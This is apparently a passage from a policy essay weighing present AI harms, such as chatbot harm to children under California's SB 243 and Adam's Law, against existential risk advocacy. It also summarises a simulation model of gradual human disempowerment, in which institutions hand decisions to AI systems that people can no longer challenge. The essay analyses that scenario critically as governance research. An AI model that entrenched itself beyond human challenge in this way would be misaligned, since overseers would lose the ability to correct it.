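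One of the paper's authors works for the Future of Life Institute, which campaigns on existential risk, but readers can check the paper's reasoning. Its weak point is its comparison, because attention to present harms could have grown alongside talk of extinction and still have grown less than it would have without that talk. Hoes and Gilardi's experiments can't settle this, because they measured what individuals think rather than which issues institutions drop.

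On 11 September 2025, the day California's legislature passed SB 243, the Assembly's privacy committee held a hearing on SB 53. The committee's chair, Rebecca Bauer-Kahan, later co-wrote Adam's Law. The same people could evidently work on both kinds of harm in the same week. That counts against a strict version of the distraction argument, at least for a legislature with a large staff, though a charity with four employees might have to choose one kind of harm to work on.

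### Can personal harms open the way to wider rules?

In Transformer's 2026 article *The AI safety movement needs normies*, several campaigners argue that concern about jobs, children and surveillance could get existential risk onto the political agenda. John Sherman, who runs an organisation that warns the public about extinction, calls these subjects "side roads" to his goal. The article's evidence that campaigners need them is mostly that campaigning directly on existential risk has attracted few people. That March, a San Francisco protest against the AI race drew a couple of hundred people at most, while Leading the Future, a pro-industry political funding network, had reported raising more than $75 million.

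Anton Leicht, a commentator on AI policy, expects the opposite. He worries that a movement that takes up everyone's concerns will drop existential risk, and that popular measures, such as child safety laws, aren't necessarily good policy. He would rather rely on the credibility of experts. SB 53 is some evidence for his approach, since experts wrote the report behind it, though the law is modest.

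Adam's Law contains the audits and company liability that Trippenbach and colleagues hoped for, as well as the age rules and parental controls they feared would be the only result. California will soon have auditors who examine AI products and an attorney general's office that reads their findings, and legislators could later extend these arrangements to other dangers.

For now, though, the risk assessments concern harm to children: physical or financial harm, severe psychological harm, invasions of privacy and unlawful discrimination. An auditor checking whether a chatbot flatters teenagers has no reason to check whether it could help someone design a virus. An operator can also avoid most of the requirements by keeping children off its platform, without changing its chatbot for everyone else. Denise's son Callum starts spending his evenings with an AI companion at eighteen, so he would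 be too old for the law to protect him even if he lived in California.

Laws prompted by harm to individual victims have so far led to audits and liability, but not to rules about catastrophe. To see whether they will, we could watch for legislators who cite Adam's Law as a precedent when they propose audits of frontier models. If legislators cite it only for more rules about children, that would support Leicht's view.

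### A model in which visible crises starve prevention

AlgorithmWatch fears that imagined disasters take resources from real victims. Sahoo (2026), in *Policy Myopia as a Mechanism of Gradual Disempowerment in Post-AGI Governance*, describes the reverse, in which visible crises take resources from prevention until people can no longer govern themselves. The process has three parts:

1. **Salience.** AI systems that select and spread information favour whatever attracts attention, so institutions put their money into the crises people can see.
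2. **Capacity.** Each crisis takes analysts away from long-term work. Some leave for good, and eventually nobody is left who could rebuild the work.
3. **Values.** Institutions hand more decisions to AI systems that still follow the values people held when they set the systems up, and people no longer have the means to challenge them.

In Sahoo's simulations, human capacity falls below the point of no return within 15 to 20 years. Common safeguards, such as procedures for contesting an AI's decisions, delay this to between 25 and 35 years but don't prevent it. Sahoo recommends prevention budgets that only a supermajority could change, so that nobody could divert the money in an emergency.

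These results come from a simulation, not observed data. They show what follows if attention, staff and delegation affect one another as Sahoo assumes, and the number of years also depends on those assumptions. The second part is the most believable, because anyone who has worked in a small public office has probably seen an urgent problem take over the time set aside for an important one. The loss may not be permanent, since governments also create new agencies after crises, and those agencies hire analysts.

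California could provide some evidence from 2027, when its Office of Emergency Services must start publishing yearly reports on critical safety incidents and the attorney general's office will start receiving audits of chatbot operators. Researchers could count the staff working on critical safety incidents and on chatbots, and see what happens to the incident staff after a widely reported death. If incident analysts moved to chatbot cases and nobody replaced them, that would support Sahoo's second step. SB 243 itself is unlikely to cause such a shift, since the public health department expected its existing staff to handle the new reports.
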